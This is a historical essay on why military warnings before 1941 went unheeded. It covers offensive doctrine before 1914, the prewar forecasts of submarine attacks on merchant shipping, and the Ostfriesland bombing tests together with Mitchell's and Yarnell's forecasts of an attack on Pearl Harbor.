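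Russia and Japan fought in Manchuria in 1904 and 1905 with machine guns, quick-firing artillery, barbed wire and trenches. Every great power sent observers, and staff officers at home studied their reports closely, according to HistoryNet. The observers saw Japanese infantry repeatedly attack entrenched Russians, suffer terrible losses and win. One French officer described an assault in which whole units fell among the wire and mines and others took their place, until the Russians fired a last volley and ran.

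Most European observers of the Russo-Japanese War concluded that infantry bayonet assaults were still possible and necessary. The British general Altham called the assault "the supreme moment of the fight". Roads to the Great War (2020) notes that belief in attack had wavered after the Boer War. Many soldiers took the Japanese victories as confirmation that superior morale could overcome firepower.

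The same war also supports the opposite conclusion. According to the Austrian Bundesheer's journal, all four Japanese offensives against Port Arthur were frontal, and none fully broke the Russian defence. The fourth captured a hill among the outposts, which allowed the Japanese to destroy the Russian Pacific fleet. In Echevarria's account, Japanese attacks succeeded when enough heavy artillery and machine guns supported them. In 1905, it would have been fair to conclude that infantry could take trenches if it had enough guns and its country would accept the losses. The German army acted on the need for guns by greatly expanding its field army's heavy artillery.

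The beliefs an observer arrived with shaped what he learned. *Aspects of the Russo Japanese War* (Towle, 1998) gives a naval example. Captain Pakenham, who watched a battle from the Japanese flagship, reported that shooting improved after the Japanese abandoned central control of their guns. Admiral Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, accepted Pakenham's evidence that future battles would take place at long range but rejected his comments on control. Critics could fairly call this selective, but the First World War proved Fisher right. He was also right to reject the American naval writer Mahan's conclusion that speed mattered little for warships. People who read the land battles selectively were as confident as Fisher, and nobody could reliably tell in advance which of them had picked the right facts.

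Earlier wars, which Cancian (2016) reviews in *Slaughter on the Somme*, also gave generals conflicting evidence about whether firepower would produce deadlock. The 35 miles of siege lines around Richmond and Petersburg in 1864–65 resembled the Western Front, but armies in the western theatre of the American Civil War kept moving. Prussia beat Austria in seven weeks in 1866. The first Balkan war, in 1912–13, lasted eight months, and the second lasted only weeks. Cancian attributes the deadlock of 1914 to a new combination of plentiful machine guns and quick-firing artillery, huge armies and a relatively narrow front. On the longer Eastern Front, armies continued to manoeuvre.

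Echevarria similarly finds that the wars of 1877 to 1905 provided no "genuine and unambiguous" sign that the prevailing assumptions were wrong, because differences in terrain, training, equipment and leadership always offered another explanation. In *America's Future Commanders Observed the Russo-Japanese War*, Greenwood (2020) likewise thinks the tactical lessons of Manchuria were more obvious after 1918 than before 1914.

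This defence of the generals is persuasive about any single army, but it does not easily explain why they all made the same choice. If the evidence was ambiguous, some armies should have chosen defensive plans. According to Van Evera, every European power adopted an offensive doctrine between 1892 and 1913. That they all erred in the same direction suggests that something besides the evidence influenced them.

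### Theories of the preference for attack

Van Evera's own explanation is a widespread false belief, which he calls the "cult of the offensive". Armies glorified attack, and politicians and the public came to assume that attackers had the advantage and that wars would be short. General Haking of the British army wrote that the offensive would win "as sure as there is a sun in the heavens". Van Evera considers this belief a principal cause of the war. He argues that if leaders had understood the power of defence, Germany could have let Russia build up its army without panicking, governments could have mobilised more slowly, and the quarrel between Austria and Serbia would probably have stayed small. His theory predicts that better information about firepower would have made leaders more cautious.

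One of Van Evera's examples fits that prediction poorly. The German general Friedrich von Bernhardi conceded that defence was the stronger form of fighting, yet insisted that attack was far superior in the conduct of war as a whole. He accepted the facts about rifles but did not think they meant armies should plan to defend, so more such facts would not have changed his mind.

The political scientist Jack Snyder attributed these plans to the interests and habits of general staffs. Knowledge Should Be Free's *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984* (2021), a set of notes on his 1984 article, summarises his reasoning. Officers train to expect war, so they favour striking before an enemy grows stronger. They can plan an attack in detail, whereas defence forces them to improvise. A plan for quick victory also brings an army prestige and leaves diplomats little to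 do. Snyder therefore expects armies to prefer attack regardless of the weapons available, and most strongly where relations with civilian leaders have broken down.

In Germany, the elder Moltke believed by the 1890s that defence had the advantage, and in 1890 he proposed dividing the army equally between east and west and standing on the defensive. After Alfred von Schlieffen became chief of staff in 1891, the staff refused to consider this. Schlieffen's own war games indicated that the French could defeat his offensive by moving troops by rail, as they did in 1914. When he saw the strength of the defence in Manchuria, he concluded that attackers would have to try harder. In 1912 the staff tested the alternative of attacking Russia first while holding off France. The staff added Belgian and Dutch troops to the attackers in the west and made the German defence unrealistically weak. The alternative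 failed under these assumptions, although earlier games had shown that a small German force could stop a French attack.

In France the timing supports Snyder too. The Dreyfus affair, in which the army had wrongly convicted a Jewish officer of treason, destroyed trust between officers and republican politicians. A new government chose commanders for their politics and cut military service to two years. Everyone agreed that short-service conscripts and reservists could defend but not attack, so officers who wanted a long-service professional army had a reason to insist on attack. In 1911 General Michel, the commander-in-chief, proposed a defensive line, manned partly by reservists, along the border with Belgium, the country the German army came through three years later. Joseph Joffre and other generals used the ideas of an aggressive group of younger officers to get Michel dismissed, and Joffre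 took his place.

But the French and Russians also had a strategic reason to attack. *Imagined War* (Morgan-Owen, 2025) argues that Joffre intended a series of limited offensives to hold German troops in the west while Russia attacked in the east. If either ally had stayed on the defensive, Germany could have concentrated its forces on the other. This can explain why the French attacked at all without assuming bias, but it doesn't explain why German officers tilted their war game, or why Russia chose the plan it did. One group of Russian generals wanted to attack Germany and another wanted to attack Austria-Hungary. No civilian authority settled the dispute, so the army attempted both attacks with too few men for each.

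Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), a study of Britain, France and Germany between the world wars, agrees that armies left to themselves prefer attack and seldom innovate. Posen expects civilians to intervene when the danger of war grows, often with expert help from dissident officers. The crises over Morocco and the Balkans before 1914 should therefore have led ministers to examine their armies' plans. German ministers mostly deferred to the army. Chancellor Bülow gave way at once to Schlieffen on invading neutral Belgium, and Foreign Secretary Jagow later raised the question but dropped it after a memorandum from Schlieffen's successor, the younger Moltke. French ministers did intervene, but over officers' politics and the length of service, and the officers responded with a more extreme doctrine. Civilian pressure is unlikely to correct a doctrine if civilians threaten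 the army without examining how it plans to fight.

Stephen Rosen, in *Winning the Next War* (1991), puts less faith in civilians and dissidents. He argues that peacetime innovation succeeds when respected senior officers develop a new idea of how to win and open a path to promotion for the younger officers who practise it. Roberts's reforms in Britain fit the first half of this argument. The German light infantry, the *Jäger*, show the value of a protected place for new methods. Their traditions favoured individual fighting, and they kept the Boer methods that other units dropped. They later supplied some of the first storm troops, who attacked trenches in small groups with grenades and light machine guns. But Joffre's sponsorship of the younger French officers fits Rosen's theory equally well, and it spread a disastrous idea, so the theory explains which ideas take hold in an army better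 than it explains whether they are right.

Snyder's explanation is the best overall because it accounts for both why armies erred in the same direction and why France erred when it did. It is weaker for Britain, where politicians controlled the army but officers such as Haking still advocated attacking. Snyder adds that staffs read the same books and copy armies they respect, which may explain the British case.

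### Did leaders expect a short war?

Recent work has largely overturned historians' long-held view that the leaders of 1914 chose war because they thought it would soon be over. Howard had expressed the older view when he wrote that people generally expected the war to last no longer than the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. Morgan-Owen finds no consensus among military or political leaders in any country that the war would be short, and he argues that historians should instead ask why leaders chose war despite knowing what it might mean.

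His evidence is strongest for Britain. The government started raising mass armies that could not fight until well into 1915, with remarkably little political debate. The Admiralty ordered warships that would enter service in mid-1915 at the earliest, and requisitioned millions of tons of merchant shipping.

German planners disagreed about how long a war would last. Schlieffen thought France would fall within weeks, and the war ministry expected whichever side lost the first battles to give up, because modern economies were so fragile. The younger Moltke expected a long war. He removed the Netherlands from the invasion plan so that Germany could keep importing through a neutral country, and he tried to build up long-term stocks, but the war ministry blocked them. Stein's article for 1914-1918-Online reports that both camps nevertheless agreed that a powerful offensive was necessary. Both expected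 terrible destruction, and a swift attack seemed the only way to cut it short.

Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, goes further and says that German leaders went to war "with eyes wide open" to dominate Europe, knowing that the fighting would almost certainly be long and bloody. That near-certainty is hard to reconcile with the war ministry's refusal to stockpile. Moltke did fear such a war, but the German state as a whole did not prepare for it.

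These findings weaken Van Evera's argument but do not refute it. If leaders already suspected that the war would be long, telling them so would not have stopped them. Their narrower mistake was to believe that attacking offered a good chance of making the war short. If they had known that the attack would fail, the German plan would have lost its purpose. But nobody could prove this beforehand, and the German advance almost to Paris in the first weeks of the war seemed to prove the opposite.

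Morgan-Owen cites Stig Förster's argument that German generals took this gamble partly to preserve the army's high standing in German society, which depended on its claim to deliver victories. A chief of staff who told the Kaiser that the army could no longer win a major war would have undermined that claim. Stein warns that historians have often exaggerated domestic politics as a motive for German armaments, and cites research showing that the army cared mainly about military efficiency. The two views are compatible, since generals can choose weapons on technical grounds and still be unable to admit that they cannot win.

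Fear of Russia also made warnings about the horrors of war less effective. The German staff calculated that by 1917 at the latest, Russia's strength would leave Germany no prospect of victory. Moltke considered war inevitable and said in December 1912, "the sooner, the better". He was therefore comparing war now with war later, and a warning that modern war would be ruinous made both look worse without giving him a reason to wait. It could have influenced him only if he had also believed that peace would last.

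### Where the warning failed

Armies noticed the evidence about firepower, although some of it was never published. The unpublished evidence included the reports of General Sir Montagu Gerard, who led the British observers on the Russian side in Manchuria and died during the campaign. According to Towle, Gerard saw more clearly than many of his colleagues how warfare was developing.

Most officers also believed what they read about range, rates of fire and casualties. They doubted that attacks would fail even with good tactics and plenty of artillery, and the Japanese victories gave them some reason to. For them the warning failed mainly at the third stage, the judgement about what had to change. Armies changed how they would attack but still planned to attack. Western armies completed twice as many revisions of doctrine in the last quarter of the nineteenth century as in the previous 75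 years, by Echevarria's count, and the German infantry received new regulations in 1906.

Senior commanders accepted a few warnings but could not put them into practice in time. Moltke believed in a long war and wanted to prepare for it, but in peacetime the general staff was the weakest of the army's governing bodies and could not overrule the war ministry. Late in October 1914, the commander of the German Fourth Army ordered his units to thin out their formations. By the time the order reached the troops, they were already attacking at Ypres in dense platoons against British regulars trained to shoot as individuals.

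"Unheeded" is therefore accurate if the warning was that governments should avoid a great war, or that their armies should not open one with an offensive. But it describes the politicians better than the soldiers, who had studied the evidence closely and bought heavier guns because of it. In Germany, Britain and France, civilians made the decision to go to war, and Morgan-Owen finds that they either accepted the soldiers' reasoning because it came from professionals or felt unable to challenge it.

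## Submarine attacks on merchant ships, and why admirals ruled them out

In 1914 Britain imported most of its wheat, and its navy expected to defend that trade against surface warships, which were supposed to follow the prize rules. As the BBC's *Arthur Conan Doyle's eerie vision of the future of war* explains, a warship could stop a merchant ship, search it, and take it into port if it was carrying supplies for the enemy. A submarine could hardly do any of this.

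Three men published or circulated warnings about submarines in 1913 and 1914: Admiral Fisher, who had led the navy until 1910; Admiral Sir Percy Scott, who had transformed its gunnery; and Arthur Conan Doyle, the creator of Sherlock Holmes. Fisher and Doyle concentrated on the threat to trade, while Scott's warning was mainly about battleships.

### Fisher's memoranda

Fisher (1913) argued in a June memorandum that submarines made the Mediterranean too dangerous for large warships and for trade. In October he told Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, that the price of one Dreadnought-type battleship would buy at least 20 big submarines.

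Fisher wrote most fully about attacks on trade in a memorandum that he dated to January 1914 and later printed in his memoirs (Fisher (1919), in *Records*). He asked what a submarine could do with a merchant ship once it had found one. The submarine had no spare men to sail the ship to port and could not escort it there. Disabling the ship's engines would gain little. A warning shot might give the submarine away to a ship that carried guns, and the submarine would still have to sink the ship afterwards. He concluded that a navy that used submarines against trade would have to sink the merchant ships they caught.

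He called this barbarous and acknowledged that it broke international law. He did not say Germany would certainly do it, but he thought Britain's only answers were reprisals and making the Straits of Dover as hard to pass as possible. He also noticed that Britain had begun arming merchant ships, which would let a German captain plead self-defence.

Fisher's memorandum reached very few people. The minister Bonar Law told the Commons that it went personally to the Prime Minister and to Churchill, but not to the Board of Admiralty or the Committee of Imperial Defence (Hansard, 1918). The admirals on the Board may still have known of it. On Christmas Day 1913 Churchill sent the three senior ones a minute about a paper of Fisher's on submarines, probably an earlier version of the memorandum (Churchill, 1913).

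Historians commonly quote Churchill as replying to Fisher that he did not believe a civilised power would ever sink merchant ships in this way. But he did take the submarine seriously as a weapon. According to the newspaper article *Submarine Menace*, he said in March 1914 that its "ever-growing power, radius, and seaworthiness" called the whole system of naval architecture into question.

### Percy Scott's letter

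The Times published Scott's letter on 5 June 1914, and Burroughs (2015) reproduces its main points in *Admiral Sir Percy Scott*. Scott wrote that no warship would dare to do its jobs, such as bombarding ports, blockading them and escorting landings, within sight of a coast that submarines protected. He also wrote that no enemy fleet would put to sea to be fought. He concluded that battleships were useless and that Britain should buy submarines and aircraft.

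Scott found it difficult to see how anyone could interfere much with British commerce if British submarines closed the exits from the North Sea and the Mediterranean. *The Submarine's Part* (1914), a cabled summary in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, adds that he thought Britain would be at a great disadvantage against an enemy with plenty of submarines.

The Press' *Naval Warfare* (1914) reports several replies to Scott's letter. Admiral Bridgeman, a former head of the navy, said it contained nothing new to the Admiralty except the advice to cut shipbuilding at once and rely on undeveloped weapons. Lord Sydenham called Scott's theory a "fantastic dream", because aeroplanes could not scout at night or in fog and submarines were very vulnerable on the surface. Sir Philip Watts, who had designed the Dreadnought, said a submarine could not attack at night without searchlights, which would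 reveal its position. A German submarine disproved this on 1 January 1915 by sinking the battleship Formidable in the dark.

Other critics worried about the letter's effects. The Press (1914) quotes the secretary of the Navy League, which campaigned for a strong fleet, as saying that Scott could harm British supremacy just when economists wanted to cut spending on armaments. Scott answered in July that submarines would not make defence cheaper, because Britain would need so many (The Press' *Naval Affairs* (1914)).

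The best objection came from a Berlin newspaper, the Post, which mocked Scott by saying that if Britain gave up its battleships, Germany would keep its own and gratefully inherit supremacy at sea. Keeping the battleships would waste a great deal of money if Scott was right, but giving them up could lose Britain control of the sea without a fight if he was wrong. Bridgeman's caution about shipbuilding was therefore sensible, but it didn't justify neglecting defences against submarines, which Britain could have developed while keeping its fleet.

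### Conan Doyle's "Danger!"

Doyle had tried to interest naval men and editors in the danger before the Strand Magazine printed his story in July 1914. *Danger! Conan Doyle and the Submarine* (Price, 1996) describes the plot. Norland, a small invented country, has eight submarines and no hope of beating the British fleet. Its Captain Sirius avoids the fleet and sinks food ships, including neutral ones. The price of wheat rises from 35 shillings to 52 within three days, and later to 66. Starving crowds attack officials, and after 33 days Britain makes peace.

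Doyle's February 1913 article, *Great Britain and the Next War*, had been more cautious. He could not imagine submarines cutting off supplies entirely, or even to a very large extent, but he was certain that they would raise the price of whatever got through and that people would suffer.

The Strand asked experts to comment on the story, and the Weekly Dispatch's *Stolen Blockade Plan* (1915) reprinted eight of their replies. Three largely agreed with Doyle. The sea writer Frank Bullen called such an attack "eminently probable", and Admiral Seymour thought submarines might do what the story described with very good luck. Admiral Kennedy expected a few daring commanders to do a lot of damage, but not to destroy the whole import trade. Admiral Domvile doubted a submarine could stay at sea for so long without refuelling.

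Admiral Penrose-Fitzgerald did not believe a "civilised nation" would torpedo defenceless merchant ships. Admiral Henderson thought nobody would sink neutral vessels, because no nation would permit it. F. T. Jane, the editor of Fighting Ships, wanted to hang captains who did so, which suggests he thought it could happen.

Later writers have made these experts sound more foolish than they were. Only two of the five admirals in the Weekly Dispatch relied on the enemy's decency to rule out such attacks, and one of them, Henderson, also had technical objections. Yet the historian Peter Buitenhuis, quoted in the introduction to an online edition of Conan Doyle's *Great Britain and the Next War* (1913), wrote that seven experts replied and all scorned the story.

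| Type of reply | Who made it | How it held up |
|---|---|---|
| Technical doubt | Sydenham, Watts and Bridge to Scott; Kennedy, Domvile, Henderson and Jane to Doyle | Mostly fair in 1914, but out of date by 1917 |
| "Nothing new" | Bridgeman to Scott | Right about keeping battleships, but the Admiralty had few defences ready |
| Moral disbelief | Churchill to Fisher; Penrose-Fitzgerald and Henderson to Doyle | Wrong by February 1915 |
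| Agreement | White, Bullen and Seymour to Doyle | Right about the danger, too generous about eight submarines |

Admiral Bridge thought that nobody had tested submarines or torpedoes enough to justify Scott's conclusion. Arnold White, a naval writer, agreed with Doyle that the food supply was Britain's weak point.

### The campaigns of 1915 and 1917

War broke out a month after Doyle's story appeared. On 22 September 1914 a single German submarine sank three old British cruisers, killing 1,459 men. In October another became the first to sink a merchant ship. The Evening Post's *Germany's Navy* (1914) reported that by December Admiral Tirpitz, the German navy minister, was saying the larger submarines had proved able to go round England and stay out for 14 days. That was less than half the time Doyle had imagined, but long enough to attack shipping on every British coast.

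When Tirpitz suggested sinking all enemy merchant ships, The Spectator (1915) called the idea "unmitigated murder". Germany then announced that from 18 February it would destroy every enemy merchant ship in the waters around Britain, and that neutral ships there would also be in danger. The Spectator thought this "too childish". Churchill told the Commons that civilised states had never before practised such warfare (United Press Association's *Great Overseas Convoy*).

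Doyle himself expected the campaign of 1915 to fail. He told the Weekly Dispatch that it was "murderous and unscrupulous but futile", and that submarines would have been a real danger only if the war had come five years later. He was right about 1915. In May a submarine torpedoed the liner Lusitania, killing almost 1,200 people, 128 of them American. The outrage led Germany to restrict its attacks, and Churchill (1923), in *The World Crisis*, counted this first campaign as a British victory. But submarines became a real danger after two and a half years, half the time Doyle had expected.

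In February 1917 Germany resumed attacking all merchant ships bound for Britain, including neutral ones. German submarines sank 1,845,000 tons of shipping between February and April, according to the BBC. April was the worst month of the war for shipping losses. The historian Duncan Redford told the BBC that people feared Britain would have to give up, and that by some estimates it had only a few weeks' worth of food left.

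The navy then began to gather merchant ships into convoys, groups escorted by warships. Submarines had been able to pick off ships one at a time, but now they had to find a whole group and attack it in front of its escorts. Losses fell, and in 1918 they averaged less than half the monthly rate of early 1917.

### Why the moral reply failed

Fisher and the admirals who trusted in German restraint agreed on the most important technical point, that a submarine could not attack trade effectively and also obey the law. Fisher concluded that Germany might abandon the law, but Penrose-Fitzgerald took the same point to mean that merchant ships were safe. American newspapers still made Penrose-Fitzgerald's argument in December 1914, when they pointed out that Germany could not use submarines against merchant ships without breaking international rules.

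The disagreement was therefore about how Germany would behave, which no naval trial could settle. In simple terms:

P(campaign) = P(Germany is able) × P(Germany is willing, given that it is able)

Suppose an admiral put the second factor at 2%. Even if he was certain that submarines could carry out a campaign, he would put the chance of one at only 2%, so Fisher's evidence about range and speed could make almost no difference to him.

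But Germany's willingness to break the rule depended partly on what its submarines could do. The more ships they could sink, the more Germany stood to gain by breaking it, and the temptation would grow if the war went badly. An admiral who accepted the technical forecast should also have raised his estimate of Germany's willingness. Instead, the admirals who replied on moral grounds assumed that a country facing defeat would keep a rule that governments had respected in peacetime, when they had nothing to gain by breaking it.

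The rule did have some force, because breaking it was risky. *War & insurance* says Germany's timing depended on how neutral countries, above all the United States, were likely to react, and on whether Germany had enough submarines to make the campaign effective. In 1915 it had few submarines, and provoking neutral countries could do it great harm. By 1917 it had more than a hundred, the war on land was deadlocked, and the British blockade was causing hunger at home. German leaders gambled that Britain would starve before American soldiers could affect the outcome.

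Henderson was partly right. The BBC quotes him as predicting that sinking neutral ships would "only recoil on the heads of the perpetrators", and the United States did declare war in April 1917. But he wrongly assumed that no country would try a policy with such bad consequences.

Even desperate governments may keep some rules. Germany had nerve gas in 1945 but did not use it on the battlefield even as it faced defeat, probably in part because it feared retaliation. The admirals needed to ask what would happen to Germany if it sank merchant ships, and whether that would still deter it after two years of war. Fisher came closer to asking this, though he too judged the enemy partly by his own attitude to war. "The essence of war is violence," he wrote in the memorandum, "and moderation in war is imbecility." Churchill came round to a similar view, writing in *The World Crisis* that by the end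 of the war, torture and cannibalism were the only expedients that the civilised states had denied themselves.

### How accurate were the warners?

Fisher made the best forecast about trade. He foresaw that submarines would sink ships without warning, that neutrals would suffer, and that Britain would have no defence ready. But he was wrong that surface ships could no longer maintain a blockade. The Royal Navy blockaded Germany from a distance, mainly with surface warships, and in the preface to *Records* Fisher credits an effective blockade with winning the war.

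Scott was right that submarines endangered fleets even in harbour. In November 1914 he visited the main British fleet at Scapa Flow, an anchorage in the Orkneys with few defences against submarines. By his own account, he asked the fleet's commander, Jellicoe, whether they would still be there in the morning, and Jellicoe answered, "I wonder." But battleships were still useful, and the fleet survived to fight the German fleet at Jutland in 1916. In his memoirs, Scott also blamed the loss of four million tons of merchant shipping on the failure to heed his warning, although in his letter he had expected British trade to be fairly safe.

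Doyle correctly predicted that submarines would attack merchant ships, but he greatly overestimated what a few of them could do. In his story, eight submarines force Britain to make peace in 33 days. In the war, more than a hundred failed to do so in 21 months of unrestricted attacks. Kennedy and Henderson had told him that eight were too few. His 1913 article, which predicted higher prices and privation, was a better forecast than the story that made him famous as a prophet.

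None of the three men proposed convoys for merchant ships, which were the most effective defence, so even an Admiralty that believed them would have had to find that defence for itself. Fisher wanted to obstruct the Straits of Dover and threaten reprisals, Scott wanted more submarines, and Doyle wanted a Channel tunnel, stores of grain and more food grown at home. Doyle's plans would have taken years, but he published the story only a month before the war.

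The Admiralty already knew how to protect ships by convoy. In the February 1915 speech that described the new German threat, Churchill mentioned convoys of sixty Australian and forty Canadian ships that had crossed the oceans under naval protection. But the Admiralty did not adopt convoys generally for merchant ships until 1917. It was also slow to supply weapons. Scott complained that he and two other officers had each proposed a depth charge, a bomb that explodes underwater, in October and November 1914, and that the navy did not get them until 1916. He had a grievance against the Admiralty and probably exaggerated how quickly it could have produced them. But German submarines were already sinking merchant ships by then, so disbelief that a civilised nation would attack them can no longer explain the delay.

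## Aircraft against warships: tests and exercises that did not settle the argument

Percy Scott argued that aircraft and submarines had made battleships useless, but he could not test the claim. In July 1921, American airmen bombed and sank the Ostfriesland, a battleship that Germany had handed over after the war and that the United States had agreed to destroy or disarm by 9 August. Admirals, members of Congress and about fifty reporters watched, but the argument over battleships went on for another twenty years.

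Brigadier General William "Billy" Mitchell, who had commanded American air units in France, had campaigned for the test. He wanted an air force independent of the Army and the Navy. The Navy set the rules and put one of its captains, Alfred Johnson, in charge of the air operations.

### The rules and the bombs

The two services knew before the test that they wanted different things from it. At a planning conference in May, Captain Kurtz of the Navy said the main object was to learn what explosives did to ships. The airmen would start with small bombs and move up to bigger ones, and inspectors would go aboard between attacks. Mitchell said that once his men got going they would want to "push it". Captain Watts answered that this was all right for destroying a ship, but the Navy wanted to determine the effect. The minutes are in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Naval Bombing Experiments*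 (1921).

The Navy wanted the target about 60 miles offshore, but Mitchell proposed a site 30 miles off Cape Hatteras so that a plane with one failed engine could get home. Air Force Magazine's *Billy Mitchell and the Battleships* (2008) presents the Navy's rules as obstacles meant to make Mitchell fail, and says the Navy insisted on at least 100 fathoms of water. In the minutes, however, the Navy asks for 50 fathoms, and Mitchell suggests the 100-fathom site.

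Johnson (1921), in *The Naval Bombing Experiments*, listed what hit the Ostfriesland:

| Attack | Bombs dropped | Direct hits | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July, Navy | 33 of 250 lb and 8 of 550 lb | 12 | Little damage above water, some leaks below |
| 20 July, Army | 11 of 600 lb | 1 | A hole in the forecastle, more leaks |
| 21 July, morning, Army | 5 of 1,000 lb | 3 | Another hole in the forecastle; stern five feet down by noon |
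| 21 July, midday, Army | 7 of 2,000 lb | 0 | Sank 22 minutes after the first bomb |

Sixteen of the 64 bombs hit the ship, but the near misses sank it. A bomb that bursts underwater beside the hull acts like a mine, whereas one that bursts on an open deck loses most of its force to the air. In *The Naval Bombing Experiments Off the Virginia Capes* (1959), Johnson recalled telling Mitchell before the test that a 100-pound practice bomb had damaged a minesweeper's machinery without touching the ship. Mitchell ordered his crews to aim the 2,000-pound bombs for near misses.

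Near misses also let the airmen get around a rule. The services had agreed that the Army could make at least two hits with its largest bombs, but a bomb in the water was not clearly a hit. Mitchell had asked in May whether it would count, and Kurtz had left that to the board of observers. On the day, Johnson told the airmen to bring no more than three of the big bombs. Mitchell sent eight aircraft, and seven arrived. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Book Review* (2014), about Thomas Wildenberg's history of the dispute, says the Army airmen wilfully broke the rules and compromised the Navy's experiment. Mitchell had a fair case under the original agreement, but because of his haste nobody inspected the hull between the 2,000-pound bombs or learned how many of them a battleship could survive.

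### One sinking, two conclusions

Mitchell reported that none of the target ships would have stayed serviceable for ten minutes if the Army had attacked as it wished. A joint board of the Army and Navy concluded that aircraft had added to the dangers battleships faced but had not made them obsolete. According to The Press' *Bombs and Battleships* (1921), naval officers said that the tests had only proved what everybody already knew, and that in war the Ostfriesland would have survived practically undamaged.

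The sinking proved some Navy officials wrong about what a bomb could do. After the Navy tested explosives on the old battleship Indiana in 1920, its director of gunnery reported that bombs were unlikely to destroy a modern battleship or even put one completely out of action. Josephus Daniels, then Secretary of the Navy, offered to stand bareheaded on the deck of any battleship that Mitchell attacked.

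The Ostfriesland test left open what bombers would do in a war. The ship was at anchor, with no crew to pump out water, no guns firing and no fighters overhead. A line of destroyers marked the route to it, and the airmen bombed from about 2,000 feet in good weather. *Billy Mitchell and the Ostfriesland Part 3*, on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, argues that the ship sank mainly from slow flooding through a hull that was no longer watertight, and that a competent crew could easily have contained the first day's damage. This is probably right, because the first day's bombs did so little. We can only guess whether a crew could have coped with the 2,000-pound bombs.

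A better test of bombing at sea had taken place three weeks earlier. Thirteen naval seaplanes had to find the old battleship Iowa, which was steering a zigzag course by radio control somewhere 50 to 100 miles offshore, and attack it with concrete bombs from 4,000 feet. They found it, but only two of their 80 bombs hit. Johnson estimated that 15 would have hit a ship as large as the Ostfriesland. That puts the hit rate between 2.5% and 19%, compared with 25% for the anchored Ostfriesland, even though the Iowa was moving slowly and not shooting back. Mitchell had declined to take part because he thought dummy bombs made the attack meaningless, but no trial that summer combined live bombs with a moving battleship.

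The trials also left out torpedoes. Mitchell asked for them, but the naval officers at the conference had orders not to use any. After the tests, a naval squadron made a practice torpedo attack on four battleships steaming at 17 knots and, by Johnson's account, scored very well. This exercise was much closer than the trials to how aircraft later sank battleships. On 10 December 1941, Japanese aircraft sank the British battleship Prince of Wales and battlecruiser Repulse under way off Malaya, mostly with torpedoes.

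In 1925 the Navy's General Board, its senior advisers, explained why it did not fear bombers. According to Time's *Direct Hits*, the Board argued that bombers flying too high for anti-aircraft guns to reach would seldom hit a ship. Bombs dropped from lower down would fall too slowly to pierce deck armour, and explosions in the water would not seriously endanger a modern hull. The first claim held up well. Johnson wrote in 1959 that, as far as he had heard, no high-flying Japanese bomber ever hit an American warship under way at sea. Dive bombers, torpedo planes and suicide pilots did the damage. The Board's reasoning was a good answer to the kind of attack Mitchell had demonstrated, but it didn't cover torpedoes.

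### The Navy's airmen against Mitchell

The Navy did invest in aircraft. Congress authorised a naval Bureau of Aeronautics nine days before the Ostfriesland sank. The Navy commissioned its first aircraft carrier in 1922 and two much larger ones, the Lexington and the Saratoga, in 1927. Between July 1921 and July 1925, 267 officers completed its flying course (U.S. Naval Institute, *Report of Lampert Aircraft Committee*, 1926). In January 1929 it tested a carrier force operating independently of the battleships. The exercise showed both the force's potential and how easily an enemy could damage it (Naval History and Heritage Command, *Fleet Problem IX*). By December 1941 the Navy had seven large carriers and had ordered eleven more.

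Johnson believed in naval aviation. He wrote in 1921 that real fleet aviation required carriers, and that a navy without a well-trained air force would be in serious danger against a navy that had one. But he thought ships more than 200 miles from shore were fairly safe until heavy bombers could fly from carriers. That was a reasonable judgement of the aircraft of 1921, and it became dangerous only if officers kept repeating it after aircraft had improved.

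The Navy's airmen should have been Mitchell's allies, but his plan would have transferred their aircraft to a new service. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Billy Mitchell Takes on the Navy* shows how he lost their support. In April 1919 he had a friendly hearing before the General Board, and both sides agreed that they needed to test how vulnerable ships were. He even asked the Army for two carriers of its own. That August he told a Senate subcommittee that the Board agreed aircraft could make navies almost useless. When the Navy demanded his evidence, he cited the April hearing, and the Secretary of War had to admit that the statement was not justified. In October he told congressmen that naval aviators really favoured a separate air service, though most of the regular Navy's aviators opposed it.

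Mitchell had tied his forecast about bombs to a proposal about who should own the aircraft, so a naval aviator who accepted the forecast had to be careful to reject the proposal. Naval aviation grew instead under Rear Admiral William Moffett, a former battleship captain, which fits Rosen's theory that respected senior officers bring about innovation.

In September 1925, after a naval airship broke up in a storm, Mitchell publicly accused the War and Navy Departments of incompetence and criminal negligence. A court-martial convicted him of conduct prejudicial to good order and discipline, and he soon resigned. The Army tried him for attacking his superiors in public, not for his forecasts, though the trial gave people who disliked the forecasts an excuse to talk about his discipline instead. The headline of *This Army Pilot Proved Airplanes Could Sink Battleships and Predicted Pearl Harbor*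 (2025) ends by saying, incorrectly, that the Army fired him for it.

### Mitchell's forecast and Yarnell's raid

In 1924, after a tour of the Pacific, Mitchell wrote a forecast of an attack on Hawaii. American Heritage's *Billy Mitchell's Prophecy* prints part of it. Ten submarines would carry 60 crated fighters to Niihau, a thinly populated Hawaiian island, while two transports took 100 bombers to Midway. The bombers would fly eleven hours to join the fighters, and the combined force would attack Ford Island, in the middle of Pearl Harbor, at 7:30 in the morning, 25 minutes earlier than the real attack began.

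The Army's War Plans Division called the forecast exaggerated and unsound. Mitchell correctly predicted the enemy and the target and came close on the hour, although dawn is an obvious time for a surprise attack. He did not foresee that the planes would come from carriers, and he expected Japan to seize the islands, which it did not attempt in 1941. A planner could reasonably have thought the scheme with the crates far-fetched, but it was a mistake to dismiss the danger of an attack because that one method looked implausible.

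In a joint exercise in February 1932, an American force had to recapture Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies, from an imaginary enemy. Rear Admiral Harry Yarnell took the carriers Saratoga and Lexington ahead of the main fleet, approached in the dark through squalls, and launched 150 planes from about 40 miles offshore before sunrise on Sunday 7 February.

American Heritage's *Early Warning* describes this as a complete surprise in which dive bombers struck ships in the anchorage, no fighter opposed them, and the defenders still had not found the carriers a day later. But Yarnell's own report, the U.S. Navy's *Operations of the BLUE Air Force in Grand Joint Exercise No. 4* (1932), lists attacks on airfields and an army barracks that morning, and none on ships in the harbour. The defenders had put out dummy aircraft, scattered some of their real ones and moved their reserve ammunition,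 so they evidently expected an air raid. Army fighters attacked two of Yarnell's reconnaissance planes. A submarine fired at the Saratoga while the carrier was preparing to recover its aircraft, and at the Lexington an hour later.

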